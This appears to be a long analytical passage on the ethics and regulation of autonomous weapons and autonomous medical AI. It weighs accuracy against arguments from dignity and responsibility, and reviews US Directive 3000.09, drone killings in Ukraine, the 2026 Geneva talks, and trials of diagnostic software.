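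Enoch and colleagues want courts to be wary of bare statistics because of the incentives they create. A prisoner who knows that a court will convict him of an attack whether or not he joins it has no reason to stay out of it. Similarly, if an army treats every man of fighting age in a district as an enemy, a man there gains no safety by refusing to fight, and he may feel safer with a gun. Targeting people based on what they do gives them a reason to stay out of the war. A test on last month's data would miss this effect, so the statistical method could look more accurate than it would prove to be after a year of use.

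A more accurate method can kill more innocent people if it leads to more attacks. Analysts who list 1,000 people by hand with 80% accuracy make 200 mistakes, while software that lists 37,000 with 90% accuracy makes 3,700. The argument from saving lives assumes that both methods would produce the same number of attacks and that the army has to attack somebody. If the army can wait for better evidence, as the operator above the village could, holding fire may save more innocent people than either method.

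### Which part of the objection concerns machines

The objection that nobody should die because of a probability applies to any killing under uncertainty. Ramos acted on a probability when he gave the order to fire, although he had no figure for it. Someone who accepts that soldiers may shoot without being certain can't reject a machine merely because it reports 97% confidence.

The complaint about group evidence is stronger, but it too applies to humans as well as machines. An officer who orders a strike on a man because of his age and address makes the error that the proof paradox describes, whether or not he uses software. A drone that fires only at people who are shooting at its own side may avoid that error. Because the objection is to the evidence, an army could answer much of it by forbidding certain grounds for attack, as Heller would, and by requiring software to show which facts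 produced a score.

Machines make group evidence easier to use on a large scale. No staff of analysts could have scored almost everyone in Gaza by hand, and a precise-looking number may discourage an officer from asking what it is based on. Both effects come from how armies use software, and a longer check of the underlying intelligence would reduce them.

A narrower worry remains about weapons that select people with no human looking at each one, and Moss's diagnosis is the best statement of it. The drone in Wood's example compares shapes with a profile of a rifle, and it can rule out only the alternatives that its software can represent. A soldier who sees a bucket beside the woman can think of a mop even if nobody trained him to. Better software would recognize mops too, but in a war its designers can't list every innocent explanation in advance, and after launch nobody is there to supply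 a missing one. An officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is male has hardly looked for an innocent explanation. Armies have yet to run the kind of exercise that would show how often a soldier would think of one.

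## Dignity and responsibility as reasons to keep a human

Better accuracy alone can't answer two objections to letting machines kill people. Some people think no machine should kill a person, so they would want to ban even a weapon that killed only those whom the law of war allows soldiers to kill. Others ask who would be responsible for what the weapon does. A perfect weapon would cause no wrongful deaths, but any real one will cause some, even if it causes far fewer than soldiers do.

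### Whether a machine may kill a lawful target

Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who reported to the United Nations on unlawful killings, would forbid autonomous weapons to kill people without meaningful human control, even if they could save many lives. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), he separates whether these weapons can select targets properly from whether they should. On the first question, he calls soldiers' compliance with the law of war "appallingly low", wants machines compared with real people instead of with an ideal, and expects machines to improve.

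International law forbids taking life arbitrarily. Following the philosopher Peter Asaro, Heyns argues that a killing is arbitrary if no human has considered whether it is necessary. Whoever programs an autonomous weapon decides to kill before the situation has arisen. Heyns compares this to a law that requires judges to sentence to death everyone who meets certain criteria, which many regard as a violation of the right to life because the judge can't consider the particular case. He also cites a 2006 ruling by Germany's Constitutional Court. It struck down a law that let the defense minister have a hijacked airliner shot down to save people on the ground, partly because shooting it down would violate the dignity of those on board.

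The rest of the case concerns the person killed. For Heyns, dignity means that each person counts as an irreplaceable individual. A machine that doesn't understand the value of a life can only treat that person as an object to destroy. The person also loses any hope of mercy. After establishing that a killing is lawful, a soldier must still decide whether to do it, and sometimes he decides not to. In December 1943, the German fighter pilot Franz Stigler escorted a damaged Allied bomber to safety instead of shooting it down. An autonomous fighter would remove this second decision.

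Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons: Put Human Dignity First*, explain why some campaigners prefer the dignity argument to one about civilian deaths. If the only objection to these weapons is that they kill civilians, then using them to kill combatants is acceptable, and better technology may remove the objection.

The comparison with the death penalty is weaker than it looks, because a judge must decide what a prisoner already in custody deserves. A soldier may lawfully shoot a uniformed enemy who is asleep far behind the front, without anyone having to ask whether that man deserves to die. The argument from mercy is better because mercy is something the target could actually lose.

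### Judges and doctors

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, makes a similar argument about civilian life. She thinks something goes wrong when software sentences a defendant or decides on a patient's treatment, even if it always reaches the same conclusion as human experts. Everyone is owed respect simply for being a person, which the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect. A judge who sends a man to prison for life shows this respect by understanding what the sentence will do to him and accepting responsibility for it. Software can't do this, and an official who merely reads out its answer doesn't.

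Susienka adds that people who hand over such decisions themselves lose a reason to question the rules behind them. A judge who has to apply a harsh law to the defendant in front of her may begin to wonder whether the law is right. If nobody has to face that defendant, everyone can more easily stop asking whether the law is right.

Her argument relies on existing relationships. A doctor has a duty of care to a patient, but a soldier has no such duty to the enemy, so the argument is stronger in intensive care than in war. She goes too far when she writes that "probability tells us nothing about any individual case". A doctor who learns that 95 in 100 patients with the same signs never wake up has learned something about their own patient, even if they should try to learn more.

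Susienka's demand could make decisions less accurate, depending on what the doctor has to do to meet it. Suppose software predicts better than any neurologist whether a patient will wake up. The doctor could check that the prediction applies to this patient, accept it, sit down with the family and take responsibility for the advice. This wouldn't reduce accuracy, and she already does it with laboratory tests she couldn't perform herself. But Susienka also objects to people suppressing their own judgment because the machine is more accurate. If the doctor has to reach her own conclusion and act on it, some patients will suffer from her mistakes.

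Susienka wants people to have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and would leave the choice of cases to public debate. But she wouldn't force a human judge on someone who prefers a machine, for instance because courts in their country have a history of bias.

### The soldier in the argument and the soldier in the field

These arguments compare the machine with a person who understands what killing means and acts on that understanding. Heller, who also examined signature strikes, replies in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that hardly anyone in combat is like that, citing decades of psychological research on how bias, fear and exhaustion distort people's decisions. Few soldiers in a firefight reflect on the value of the lives they take, because they are trying to survive. Some who kill from a distance don't reflect on it either,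 and one drone pilot called the work "like a video game".

Heller also points out that armies have long killed people without knowing who they were. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet can't see its victims as individuals any more than a commander who launches an autonomous weapon can. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks out any submarine within range. Soldiers fire at places where they only suspect an enemy is hiding. If such killings don't violate the victims' dignity, it is hard to see why killings by an autonomous weapon would. In his view, such a weapon doesn't decide anything, because it carries out targeting rules that people gave it.

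The psychological research mostly concerns accuracy. Heyns could accept all of it and reply that a frightened soldier, unlike a machine, can still understand what he is doing and hold back. But an ability the soldier doesn't use does little for the man he kills. The comparison with bombing is harder to answer. Heyns can say that bombing is bad too, and he does think remote-controlled drones have already made killing less personal. But then his objection applies to much of modern war, and an army couldn't meet it by having someone approve targets on a screen.

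Heller admits that he can't refute someone who takes it as a premise that being killed by a machine is worse than a higher risk of being killed by mistake.

### Who has to prove what

Zając (2024) thinks the debate is deadlocked and that settling who has the burden of proof would help. He argues that anyone who wants to use a particular autonomous weapon should have to show through tests in realistic conditions that it can follow the law of war. He suspects that many designs would fail. Anyone who wants to ban all such weapons for other reasons should have to offer a reason as weighty and as widely shared as a country's right to defend itself. Ukraine, Taiwan and South Korea, for example, would take a serious risk if they gave up a technology that might protect them.

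In his view, the dignity arguments don't meet that standard. An army that treats enemy soldiers lawfully already respects them as much as it can while they are trying to kill its own people, and nobody has named a further duty that a weapon used lawfully would breach. If the duty is mercy, fulfilling it puts other people at risk. The crew that Stigler spared, for example, might have come back to bomb a German city.

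Zając can fairly ask for a specific duty, and Heyns's talk of reducing people to zeros and ones doesn't supply one. But Zając divides the burden in a way that favors his own side. He assumes that the weapons will bring a large military advantage, and he stresses how this would help Ukraine more than how it would help Russia, though he answers that regimes which already break the law would ignore a ban. He also wants objections to rest on values that everyone already shares, a test that the case against slavery would have failed in 1700.

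### What the person at risk would choose

If a machine acting alone kills fewer civilians by mistake than soldiers who approve every strike, a baker who lives near the front and takes no part in the fighting will want the army to use the machine, as would a parent choosing for a child. If a missile does kill the baker, she won't know who or what launched it.

An enemy conscript has good reason to want to face a human, because a weapon that never misses a combatant is more likely to kill him than a tired or merciful soldier is. The more humane process also gives him a lower chance of death, while the baker has to choose between the two. Much of the disagreement comes from thinking about different victims, since Heyns's dignity argument is mainly about people like the conscript and the promise of fewer mistakes is mainly about people like the baker.

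Heller suggests that even the conscript might prefer a machine, because it wouldn't hate him for his race or religion, and its precise shot may kill him at once where a soldier's badly aimed bullet would leave him to bleed to death. Heller also cites the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, who thinks it may be worse to plead with someone who could spare you and won't. These are guesses about what people would feel. Ozlem Ulgen cites data from Yemen as evidence that people fear machines more, but Heller notes that the drones there had human operators, so we can't tell from the data whether people would fear an autonomous weapon more than a piloted one.

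### What people say in experiments

There is more evidence on what the public thinks. Bigman and Gray, in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, had American and Canadian participants read short stories in which either a person or a computer made a life-and-death decision. In one story, a child hit by a car faces paralysis, and an operation could cure him but has a 5% chance of killing him. Each participant read one version and rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that person or computer to decide.

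| Decision | Human decides | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| The child's operation, which fails and kills him | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| The same operation, which succeeds | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| A missile strike on a terrorist, successes and failures combined | 3.53 | 1.90 |

A good outcome didn't remove the aversion. Some of the stories described the human as compassionate and the machine as lacking compassion, which might have swayed people. But when Bigman and Gray repeated the story of the failed missile strike without those descriptions, people still rated the officer higher than the machine (2.77 versus 1.65).

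Whether people accept a machine that performs better than a doctor depends on how the researchers ask. When they showed people the doctor and the machine side by side, each with a 75% success rate, only 7% chose the machine. When the machine's success rate was 95%, 72% chose it. Bigman and Gray cite a similar result by Kramer and colleagues. In another version, each participant read that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average, then judged only the doctor or only the machine. A success rate of 95% made no significant difference in this version, and people still found the machine less acceptable than the doctor.

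So most people drop their objection when they can compare the success rates, although 28% still chose a doctor who would fail 20 more children in every 100. A hospital makes a similar side-by-side comparison when it buys a system, but a patient's family is more like the people who saw only one option. A hospital that adopts the better machine should therefore expect some families to object, even if they would have chosen it themselves after seeing both success rates.

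Participants thought the machine was less able to think and much less able to feel than a human, and these ratings statistically explained much of their aversion. That fits what Heyns and Susienka say about understanding. But giving the machine an expressive voice and having it describe its emotions didn't make it significantly more acceptable.

When 100 people could choose any arrangement for the operation, 64 chose a doctor advised by the machine, 32 the doctor alone, and 4 the machine alone. The most popular choice isn't necessarily the safest, since doctors advised by AI have often done worse than the AI alone. Bigman and Gray ran these experiments years before chatbots became common, used imaginary cases, and didn't test whether people equally dislike machines making non-moral decisions.

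### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, and Sparrow, who rejects the comparison of robots with soldiers, made a related argument about weapons in 2007. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. A machine that learns, or that acts in situations too varied to list in advance, will sometimes do things that nobody could foresee.
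3. In those cases, it is unfair to hold its makers or its users responsible.
4. The machine can't be responsible either, because it isn't a moral agent.
5. Nobody is therefore responsible for some of the harm it does.

Sparrow adds that an army may wage war only if someone can justly answer for the deaths it causes. He considers the programmers, the commander and the machine, and argues that none of them can. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon would sometimes attack the wrong targets. The commander sent the weapon but didn't choose the target, and the more autonomous the weapon is, the less her orders determine what it does. Punishing the machine would be pointless, because it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that it is wrong to use such weapons and compares them to child soldiers, who can't fully answer for what they do and whom nobody fully controls. Heyns makes a legal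 version of the argument, in which the right to life includes a right to accountability, and accountability requires control.

The first step is the weakest, because people are often responsible for harm they couldn't foresee in detail when they knowingly took the risk. A drunk driver is responsible for hitting someone even though he couldn't know whom he would hit. Similarly, a commander who knows that a weapon will pick the wrong target one time in a hundred doesn't know which time it will be, but she can answer for accepting that error rate.

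Simpson thinks that some person or institution is always responsible. The candidates include the designers, the commander and especially those who authorized the weapon. But someone can be responsible without being to blame. If everyone took proper care and the expected good was large enough to justify the risk, a weapon may kill a civilian without anyone having done wrong. The same is true when a patient dies from a known side effect of a well-tested drug. Simpson accepts such gaps in blame, which also exist without AI.

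Responsibility for some recent deaths is easier to assign than the argument predicts. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Sparrow discusses the Russian drone that killed three people near a petrol station in Ukraine. He still wants autonomous weapons banned, but he doubts that this drone was fully autonomous, because a person had decided to attack gas cylinders and picked the station. That person is an obvious candidate for blame, even though nobody could call the drone back.

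### Why a commander in the loop may not be to blame

Simpson argues that putting a human in the loop often fails to close the gap. In his easy case, the ship's operator faces 1,000 targets in five seconds. It would be unfair to hold her liable for strikes she had no time to judge, but the armed forces might be tempted to blame her anyway, to protect the institution.

He then considers a case without time pressure. An AI system advising a commander at headquarters recommends a plan that breaks the conventions of tactics, as AlphaGo's move 37 broke those of Go. She can't assess the plan on its merits, because it breaks the standards she would judge it by and the system's reasoning is hidden from her. She can only consider how reliable the system's plans are in general. But establishing that was mainly the job of the people who tested the system, approved it and wrote the rules for its use.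 If she follows their rules and the plan goes wrong, it is hard to say what she should have done differently. Any blame belongs mainly to those who authorized the system and regulate its use.

Simpson extends this to plans that look ordinary. The system's approval for use still justifies following them, so the commander gets neither blame for a defeat nor praise for a victory. Simpson expects a "post-heroic era of warfare", with no more Napoleons or Nelsons. A doctor with a better diagnostic system would be in the same position, since she would confirm that the system suits the case and then adopt its recommendation. A human in the loop may therefore be no more blameworthy than one who is off it.

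This argument is convincing only to the extent that the commander can't check anything herself. If she knows that the plan depends on a mistake and sends her soldiers anyway, she is to blame, however good the system's record is.

Simpson's rule could also encourage her to defer to the system even when she has good reason not to. If she follows it, she avoids blame whatever happens, but if she overrules it and loses, she has to explain herself. And as responsibility moves up the hierarchy, it may be divided among so many testers, lawyers and procurement officials that nobody feels responsible. Heyns warns that "if everyone is responsible, in effect no one is". An army that accepts Simpson's argument would need to name the official who authorizes each system, and to judge commanders who overrule it by what they knew at the time.

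### The person who takes the blame

Simpson describes where blame should go, but in practice it often goes elsewhere. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The blame usually falls on the operator closest to the machine, which protects those who built the system and those who chose to use it. Susienka quotes a similar warning from Karen Yeung, in a study for the Council of Europe, about "largely totemic humans whose central role becomes soaking up fault".

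In 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against the company, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame, because she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had designed a job that required her to watch a car drive itself for hours, which people do badly.

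Developers can also weaken an operator's control while trying to improve the system. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, imagines testers who wrongly distrust a targeting system whenever lights flash in a corner of the screen. The developers remove the lights, and the testers then accept more of the system's correct answers. Each such change improves the results, but after many of them the operator is using a display that developers have adjusted until people agree with it, and she may have little real influence left. If the system later picks the wrong target, she will still be on record as having approved it.

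### Meaningful human control

A common answer is that human control has to be meaningful. The organization Article 36 first proposed this as a standard for each individual attack, and many participants in the international debate have adopted it. They disagree about what it requires. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
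- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognizes their own moral responsibility for its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. Automatic emergency braking can meet both if the brakes respond to pedestrians but not to shadows, and if an engineer understands their limits and answers for them. If the reports are right, Lavender seems to have met neither, although officers approved each target. It marked some people for loose connections that are no reason to kill anyone, and the officers didn't have to find out why a person had been marked.

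Davidovic's example of control without approval is Aegis, the American naval combat system. The commander can decide in advance how much autonomy the system will have against each kind of threat, depending on where the ship is. She may require a human in the loop for one kind and let the system act alone against another. The system's actions then reflect her intentions, even though she doesn't make every decision.

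A system whose reasoning nobody understands poses a problem for the tracing condition. The officials who authorize the system in Simpson's example know its record but not why it recommends a given plan. If they need to know why, no such system could meet the condition, however well it performed. Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully knowing how they work, because trials have shown that they work. A record may be enough for an AI system too, as long as the tests resemble the conditions in which people will use it, though tests of weapons often won't.

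### Approving each decision or answering for the system

Responsibility requires that someone have enough information and the power to refuse when an institution adopts or launches the system, and that others be able to identify that person afterward. It doesn't require a person to approve every decision. Adding an operator who can't judge the individual cases makes it harder to identify who was responsible.

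Dignity seems to require more. In a 2016 essay quoted by Heller, Heyns wrote that a human being "should decide afresh" for each use of force. In 2017, he asked only for deliberation somewhere in the process that leads to an attack, not necessarily at every release of force. He could even imagine people having meaningful control if they only programmed the weapon and had a real chance to override it. This version is easier to put into practice, but it gives up much of the original argument, because the weapon could kill a man under a general rule while its supervisor was looking at something else, and nobody would have considered that man's life.

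Davidovic doubts that having a human approve each target is valuable in itself. Suppose an operator is allowed to attack someone in enemy territory who is wearing the enemy's uniform, carrying a rocket launcher and approaching a friendly base. She sees no significant moral difference between picking out one such person and telling a system to attack anyone who fits that description, given equally good information. She thinks the human should stay if their approval makes the system safer, but she sees no other moral reason to insist on it.

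She is right about an operator who only checks the description. But an operator who looks at the individual may notice something the description leaves out, such as that he has dropped the launcher and raised his hands. Noticing this can make the decision more accurate, and it is also the kind of attention that Heyns and Susienka think people deserve. That attention does the person little good unless it can change the decision. So approval of each case helps most with both dignity and accuracy when the reviewer can learn something new about the person and has time to act on it.

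### Whether either reason can justify extra deaths

Heyns accepts that more people may die if humans stay in control. He argues that the right to life protects a dignified life and not mere survival, so the number of lives saved can't decide the question alone. The German court's refusal to sacrifice the passengers for the people on the ground seems to support him, but the state would have killed those passengers deliberately. The baker and her neighbors could die by mistake under either method, and requiring human approval puts more of them in danger. They have dignity too, and a rule that protects the conscript's dignity but lets more of them die needs a better defense than Heyns gives.

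Some critics of autonomous weapons don't go as far as he does. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser object that machines can't act for the right reasons. In a passage that Heller quotes, they concede that cutting civilian deaths in a conflict from 10,000 to 1,000 might well outweigh this objection. They don't say how small the reduction would have to be for the objection to outweigh it.

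Dignity is a better reason when the person who wants a human decision also bears the risk. A patient may accept slightly worse odds to have a doctor decide, and respecting that choice is part of respecting the patient. An army could also insist on human approval for attacks that endanger no civilians, such as one on soldiers in an empty desert. It would give up some military advantage and might lose more of its own soldiers, who can't refuse the risk as a patient can.

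Responsibility is an even weaker reason to accept extra deaths. The families of people killed by mistake deserve an explanation and compensation, and somebody should have a strong motive to prevent the next mistake. The official who authorized the system can meet these needs better than an operator who approved one strike among hundreds. If the operator's reviews also make the system less accurate, the army is accepting extra deaths in order to have someone to blame.

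Another version of the argument concerns the number of lives lost. Heyns fears that if machines do the killing, people will have less reason to prevent wars. Heller rejects nearly every other objection to autonomous weapons but is most persuaded by a related one, that democracies may go to war more readily if they expect to lose fewer soldiers and kill fewer civilians. He adds, however, that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect. More frequent wars, like more frequent attacks, could kill more civilians than greater accuracy saves. Tests of the weapons wouldn't reveal this effect. It would also remain if a soldier approved each target from a safe distance, because the soldier would be in no more danger than if the machine acted alone.

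## Where the line is drawn in weapons, medicine and driving

American policy doesn't require a soldier to approve each target. The main rules, in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, require weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but don't specify what level is appropriate. According to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, the phrase has been central to the American position in talks at the United Nations. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

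### Two reviews in place of an approval

The directive relies mostly on the rule-setter, the person who decides in advance how an army may use a system. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and a slightly different group of three must approve it before the armed forces receive it. They check that the design accounts for risks to people who aren't targets and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. They also check that the weapon will break off an attack, or request instructions from an operator, if it can't finish within the time and area the commander intended. A substantial change in the software, the targets, the setting or the enemy's expected countermeasures requires new reviews. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews if the military need is urgent.

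The directive sets no accuracy figure and doesn't require anyone to show that the weapon makes fewer mistakes than soldiers. Testers must work in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, until they have "sufficient confidence" in the weapon. How much confidence is sufficient depends on the potential consequences of a mistaken attack, which is much the same idea as Rudner's inductive risk. One official oversees minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive doesn't specify any. This leaves the system threshold to the department that wants the weapon, and outsiders have no figure to hold the department to.

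A weapon doesn't need the senior review if an operator selects the target and the weapon only finds and hits it. The operator can select one object or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank is too general. The directive also excludes mines, cyberweapons and anything that isn't a weapon system. An American program that only listed people for officers to bomb, as Lavender reportedly did in Gaza, might therefore not need the review, although it could affect who dies far more than a missile's homing device does.

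In June 2026, President Trump directed the US armed forces to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new command for autonomous warfare.

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants both more autonomy in weapons and firmer rules. Its draft defense bill, finished in June, urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies but would also turn the directive's review into law. Every system would have to allow human supervision, give operators a way to stop it, and keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to record failures and near misses. These records would make it possible to estimate error rates, which the directive does not. But the office that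 would check how the weapons perform in realistic conditions may not have enough staff, because the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

### Why missile defense is easier to accept

The directive also exempts some weapons that do select their own targets. The main exemption covers defending bases, ships and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. An operator must supervise the weapon, and it may fire only at equipment ("materiel"). *Ban autonomous armed robots*, by the campaign group Article 36, calls for a ban broad enough to include landmines that destroy vehicles, but concedes that missile defense might need separate consideration.

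Shooting down an incoming missile needn't kill anyone, since nobody is in it, while failing to do so may kill a ship's crew within seconds. A missile is also easier to recognize than a combatant, because few civilian objects fly at a warship that fast. Weapons that find their own targets date back more than 80 years, according to Fleming's feature in Nature. The American Mark 24 torpedo of 1943 used microphones to home in on German submarines. Early weapons like it responded to specific signals in narrowly defined situations, which made their mistakes easier to predict.

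But equipment often has people in it. Patriot batteries deployed to stop missiles shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, killing three airmen. A torpedo that sinks a submarine kills dozens of people, and Heyns's dignity objection applies to them as much as to an infantryman. The torpedo is easier to defend on accuracy because hardly any civilians travel in military submarines. A line between weapons that attack equipment and weapons that attack people therefore keeps civilians safer, but it doesn't protect the dignity of the people inside the equipment.

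### What is known about autonomous killings in Ukraine

The earliest reported case is a test near the Ukrainian town of Bakhmut in about 2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the drone maker Aero Center, described it in 2026. Ten drones flew to the front line and switched to "Terminator mode", in which software attacked any target it detected in a set area. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports that piloted drones then inspected the area and found a couple of dead Russian soldiers. People concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. Kokhanovskyy's present company took no part in the test, according to the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, although he says he knows about it firsthand.

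The evidence for the first killings is one man's account of what other people inferred from pictures. If he is right, the drones attacked whatever they found, which is what worries critics most. It isn't clear how well they chose targets compared with human pilots. A Ukrainian commander said his own pilots use only semi-autonomous drones and that people always make the key decisions.

The evidence is better for the Russian drone that killed three people near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, because investigators had wreckage to examine. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarizes a New York Times investigation. Operators had directed the drone toward a particular station, and software that could recognize propane tanks chose the target on the final stretch. Drones of this type carried a small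 Nvidia computer but no antennas for remote control. The computer's unencrypted data included images of the terrain and code specifying which kinds of objects to attack.

Operators chose the station but left the choice of tank to software, so whether the drone was autonomous depends on the definition. Under Directive 3000.09, the propane tanks at one station might count as a specific target group. If so, an American drone that worked this way could be semi-autonomous, and no senior official would have to review it. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people wouldn't have covered the original drone either, because it was looking for propane tanks. The Bakhmut drones would count as autonomous under the directive and would be covered by the ban, since nobody had selected the soldiers they reportedly killed.

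Jamming is a major reason armies want drones that can choose targets on their own. A drone that loses its radio link either fails or continues alone. An army may use software that is worse than a pilot at choosing targets, because the pilot can no longer reach the drone. Most of the medical trials test whether a machine is more accurate than a person, but that may not affect the army's decision at all.

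Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) that jamming also makes it hard to hold anyone to account. Nobody can check what a jammed drone detected or attacked, even afterward. International criminal law focuses on intent in a specific attack, but the operators at Zaporizhzhia "selected a target category, not a victim". Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants enforceable duties for states that use unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that build them. Others reply that under existing law, whoever launches a weapon remains responsible for what it does. They may be right in principle, but a prosecutor still needs evidence, as does anyone who wants to know how often these drones hit the wrong target. Requiring drones to record what they detect, on a device likely to survive the explosion, would help both.

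### Geneva and the proposed ban on targeting people

Governments discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so a few can block an agreement. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented the conference from starting negotiations on a binding treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law already covers these weapons. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, had counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one.

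The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide only afterward whether to make it binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided defended this as a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. One advantage of drafting first is that governments will have to write down what they mean by human control before they argue about its legal force. But they may choose words as vague as the existing phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" so that the United States and Russia will accept them.

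On December 3, twelve days after the conference ended, a post on the ICRC's law blog urged states to return to a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban would depend on what a weapon targets, regardless of its accuracy. Stop Killer Robots' *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2022) makes the same proposal. It cites a global survey in which opponents of autonomous weapons most often objected that machines killing people would "cross a moral line".

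Supporters point to anti-personnel landmines, which many states first restricted and then banned. The precedent is weaker than it looks, because even someone who cares only about accuracy can oppose mines, which explode under a child as readily as under a soldier. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have also withdrawn from the ban because of the threat from Russia.

The ICRC (2026) also cites the ban on blinding laser weapons, which states adopted before armies widely used such weapons. This is the better comparison because a laser can blind exactly the soldier it is aimed at, and states banned these lasers for what they do to a lawful target. To ban accurate autonomous weapons for a similar reason, states would have to agree that being killed by a machine is worse for a soldier than being shot by another soldier. Campaigners haven't yet persuaded the states with the most advanced weapons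 that it is.

### Nuclear weapons

The United States and China have found it easier to agree about nuclear weapons. After meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must control any decision to use these weapons. Their statement isn't a treaty and provides no way to check that either side complies.

The Lima statement also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the information behind it. In 1983, the software that nearly misled the Soviet command was in the warning system. A president who had ten minutes to respond to a convincing false alarm would still meet the statement's standard of human control. The Senate committee's draft has a similar gap. It would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets, which a separate bill would forbid.

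### Medical systems that work without a doctor

In medicine, regulators have let some systems diagnose patients without a doctor, and have asked for figures that the Pentagon's directive doesn't require. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorized IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to check photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy. Staff at an ordinary doctor's office take the photographs, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year.

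In *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the system on 900 people at ten primary care sites. They set minimums in advance of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, and the system achieved 87.2% and 90.7%. Experts at a specialist center provided the reference diagnoses, using more detailed images than the software had. This avoids much of the problem of scoring a machine against people who look at the same picture.

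The company didn't have to show that its software was better than an eye specialist. The software misses about one case in eight, and a good specialist might miss fewer. But many people with diabetes don't have their eyes examined every year, so their realistic alternative to the software is no examination. That is a fair reason to accept a lower standard in a doctor's office than in an eye clinic.

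In Europe, a program called ChestLink received clearance in 2022 to report normal chest X-rays by itself. It signs off an X-ray only if it is highly confident that nothing is wrong, and otherwise abstains and leaves the X-ray to a radiologist. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested it on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. The program flagged 99.1% of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, compared with 72.3% for the radiologists' original reports. Because it is so cautious, it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones.

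Of the 130 X-rays the program cleared, ten (about 8%) were abnormal, though only one of the ten was critical. The 8% figure again depends on the base rate. At a clinic where most X-rays are normal, the same program would clear many more, and a much smaller share of them would be abnormal.

Utah went further in January 2026, when it began a trial that lets software from Doctronic renew prescriptions for common drugs. According to Politico, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, and after that the software can act alone. By the rule of three, 250 renewals without an error would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.2%. That may be good enough for a blood pressure pill that the patient already takes, especially if the patient can't get an appointment and would otherwise run out. Doctronic also reported that its treatment plans matched doctors' plans in 99.2%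 of 500 urgent care cases, but that figure only measures agreement with doctors, and urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions.

Machines have also made more urgent decisions for decades. An implanted defibrillator shocks the heart when it detects a dangerous rhythm, without anyone's approval. Public defibrillators analyze the rhythm similarly, but most still need a bystander to press the button. In 1997, the American Heart Association published performance goals for their software, with a separate limit for each kind of error. The software should detect more than 90% of clear cases of ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, and withhold a shock from more than 99% of normal rhythms. A commander could set separate limits for a weapon's errors in the same way.

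### The Swedish trial and European law

AI for mammography has better evidence than any of these systems, but a radiologist still makes every decision to call a woman back. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports the full results of the Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists who used AI found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance.

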